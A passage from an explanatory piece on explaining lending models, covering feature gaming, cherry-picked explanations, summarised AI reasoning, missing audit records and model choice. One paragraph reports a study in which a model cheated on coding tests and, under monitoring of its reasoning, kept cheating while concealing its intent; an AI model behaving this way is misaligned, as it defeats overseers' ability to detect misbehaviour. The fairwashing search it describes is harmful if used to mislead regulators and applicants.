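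Some features are much easier to fake than debt. One finance professional whom Evite and colleagues interviewed had built a credit model that used app logins and cash-machine visits. The model had helped the bank find new customers, but anyone who learned that it used logins could open the app every morning to improve their score.

Rudin replies that a score people can game was probably badly designed. If the features measured creditworthiness, applicants who improved their scores would become better borrowers. This argument works only for features that cause repayment and that the lender can verify. Complex models are often more accurate because they also use features that merely predict repayment.

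Developers can train a model to account for gaming. In 2020, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight reported a field experiment in Kenya in which people could earn money by changing how they used their phones to suit an algorithm. A model that allowed for how hard each behaviour was to change made better decisions than a standard one. A lender using this approach would have to estimate how hard each behaviour is to change and give less weight to some useful predictors. It could also check documents more carefully, which takes staff time. Keeping the rule secret is cheaper, but it also prevents honest applicants from learning how to qualify.

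### Choosing a flattering account

The person who chooses the explanation method usually works for the organisation whose decision it explains. Changing the baseline alone can remove the late payment from the refused applicant's explanation, and a developer has many more settings to try.

Suppose a lender's model relies on postcode, and the developer would prefer a chart in which postcode isn't among the top four factors. Six methods with five settings each give 30 charts. If each has a 10% chance of leaving postcode out of the top four, and the charts are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

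1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

Real charts of the same decision resemble one another, so the true chance would be lower. But a developer can run the same search without intending to deceive anyone, by adjusting the settings until the chart "looks sensible". The survey suggests that few developers have a firm reason to stop at one setting rather than another.

Developers can use a program to search for an explanation that makes an unfair model look fairer than it is. In 2019, Aïvodji and colleagues generated many short rule lists that imitated an unfair model, then selected those that closely matched its decisions but appeared fairer. An outsider who saw only the selected list would not know how many others the program had rejected.

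Scientists usually address this problem by choosing their method before they see the results. A lender could record its method, baseline and settings before it explains any decisions, and report any later change. But one baseline won't suit everybody. A comparison with the average applicant may help most people but be of little use to someone who wants to know how one wrong entry affected the decision. The lender could add a second explanation for such cases, as long as it also sent the standard one.

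### Reasoning that users don't see

If the lender uses a language model, it may not be able to choose how much of the model's reasoning it sees. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users a summary instead of the raw chain of thought and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. In May 2025, Google replaced the raw reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro with summaries, and developers complained that they could no longer see where their prompts had gone wrong. Anthropic had shown the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet but began to summarise long reasoning with Claude 4, released the same month. Developers who needed the full text had to contact Anthropic's sales team.

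The commercial worry is well founded, because a rival could train its own model on any reasoning it was able to collect. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek, which published the reasoning of its model DeepSeek-R1 in full, reported that a smaller model trained on R1's answers and reasoning solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition. The same smaller model solved 47% when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error instead.

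OpenAI's second reason was to avoid having to train the reasoning to look presentable, because that could make it less honest. Its researchers tested this in March 2025 on a model that had learned to cheat at programming tasks, for instance by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A second model read the chain of thought and penalised any sign of an intention to cheat. Under strong pressure of this kind, the first model went on cheating as badly as before but stopped writing about it, so the second model detected little to penalise.

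The researchers advised developers not to train the chain of thought in this way, even though such training might have prevented some misbehaviour. Showing users a separate summary fits this advice, because the developer can polish the summary without altering the original. But the original was already incomplete, and the summary the lender sees may leave out more.

A supplier could give the full reasoning to an auditor or to selected customers under a confidentiality agreement. The recipients could then compare the summaries with the full reasoning, but the supplier would have to trust all of them not to train a model on it. A lender that needs the full text for every decision can run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers, but it must pay for the hardware and may have to accept a weaker model.

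### When someone else holds the evidence

The lender may also lack ordinary records. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026), Jankov and Piernot point out that an automated decision often passes through software from several companies. A lender's logs typically contain what it sent to an AI service and what came back, but they often omit the model version, the full prompt, any documents the service retrieved and the thresholds it applied. The supplier may have replaced the model by the time someone complains.

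Rerunning an applicant's file may not reveal that the model has changed. Suppose a supplier used Model A when the lender refused the applicant, and has since switched to Model B. The lender reruns her file, gets the same score of 60 and assumes it has the right model. It then removes the debt, gets 35 and tells her that paying it off wouldn't have helped. Without the debt, she would have scored 20 under Model A and got the loan. One matching score is weak evidence that the lender has the right model, so it should test a large set of old decisions, including applicants with only one mark.

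A better solution is to keep the evidence from the start. The lender can require its supplier to label every version, announce changes and keep old versions available for as long as an applicant can bring a complaint. Suppliers will charge for this, and some may refuse. The lender can also store the full input, settings and output for each decision. These records will contain years of personal data, so a leak would do more harm, and keeping them conflicts with the advice to delete explanations early. The lender can limit the conflict by keeping a single locked copy for disputes and deleting the rest.

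### Boosted trees or an additive model

Suppose the lender's developer has narrowed the choice to two models, each with 30 features. One uses boosted trees, like LightGBM, and is explained with SHAP. The other is an additive model with no terms for pairs of features.

| Who receives it | Boosted trees with SHAP | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | The main factors compared with a baseline, but not reliably what would change the decision | The points for each fact and the effect of changing any of them |
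| Regulator | A model to test with altered files, plus the SHAP settings | A complete formula to read, as well as a model to test |
| Competitor | Clues for training an imitation | The formula itself, after enough letters |

The boosted trees do better in the competitor's column, but the additive model's disadvantage depends on how much each letter contains. If every feature has ten ranges, the model has 300 point values. A competitor would need at least ten letters that listed the points for all 30 features, or at least 75 letters that listed only four each. It would need more in practice, because real applicants rarely fall into every range. Losing the formula seems tolerable for most lenders, because the competitor would still lack the lender's customers and repayment records.

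Accuracy is the stronger argument for the trees. If the additive model makes 14 more mistakes per 1,000 applicants than the trees do, as in the earlier estimate, and each mistake costs the lender £500 on average, those mistakes cost £7,000. If the lender refuses 400 of the 1,000, that is £17.50 per refusal. The trees save money only if the extra work of explaining, checking and defending their refusals costs less than that. Running a few altered files costs almost nothing, but an hour of a loan officer's time on a disputed refusal could easily cost more than £17.50. The lender would therefore need to know how many refusals lead to disputes. It would also need to consider the harm to applicants, since some of the 14 extra mistakes would be refusals of people who would have repaid.

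The two models are close on these figures, and staff can find and remove a bad rule from the additive model before it harms anyone. The developer should start with the additive model and look at the applicants for whom the trees predict more accurately. If late payments and high debt really are much riskier together, as in Model A, adding one term for that pair may recover most of the difference, and the applicant's letter can list it as a separate item.

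If the trees remain clearly better, the lender can reasonably use them. The developer can use SHAP to pick the facts most likely to matter, but the applicant's letter should give the scores the model produces when each of those facts is changed.
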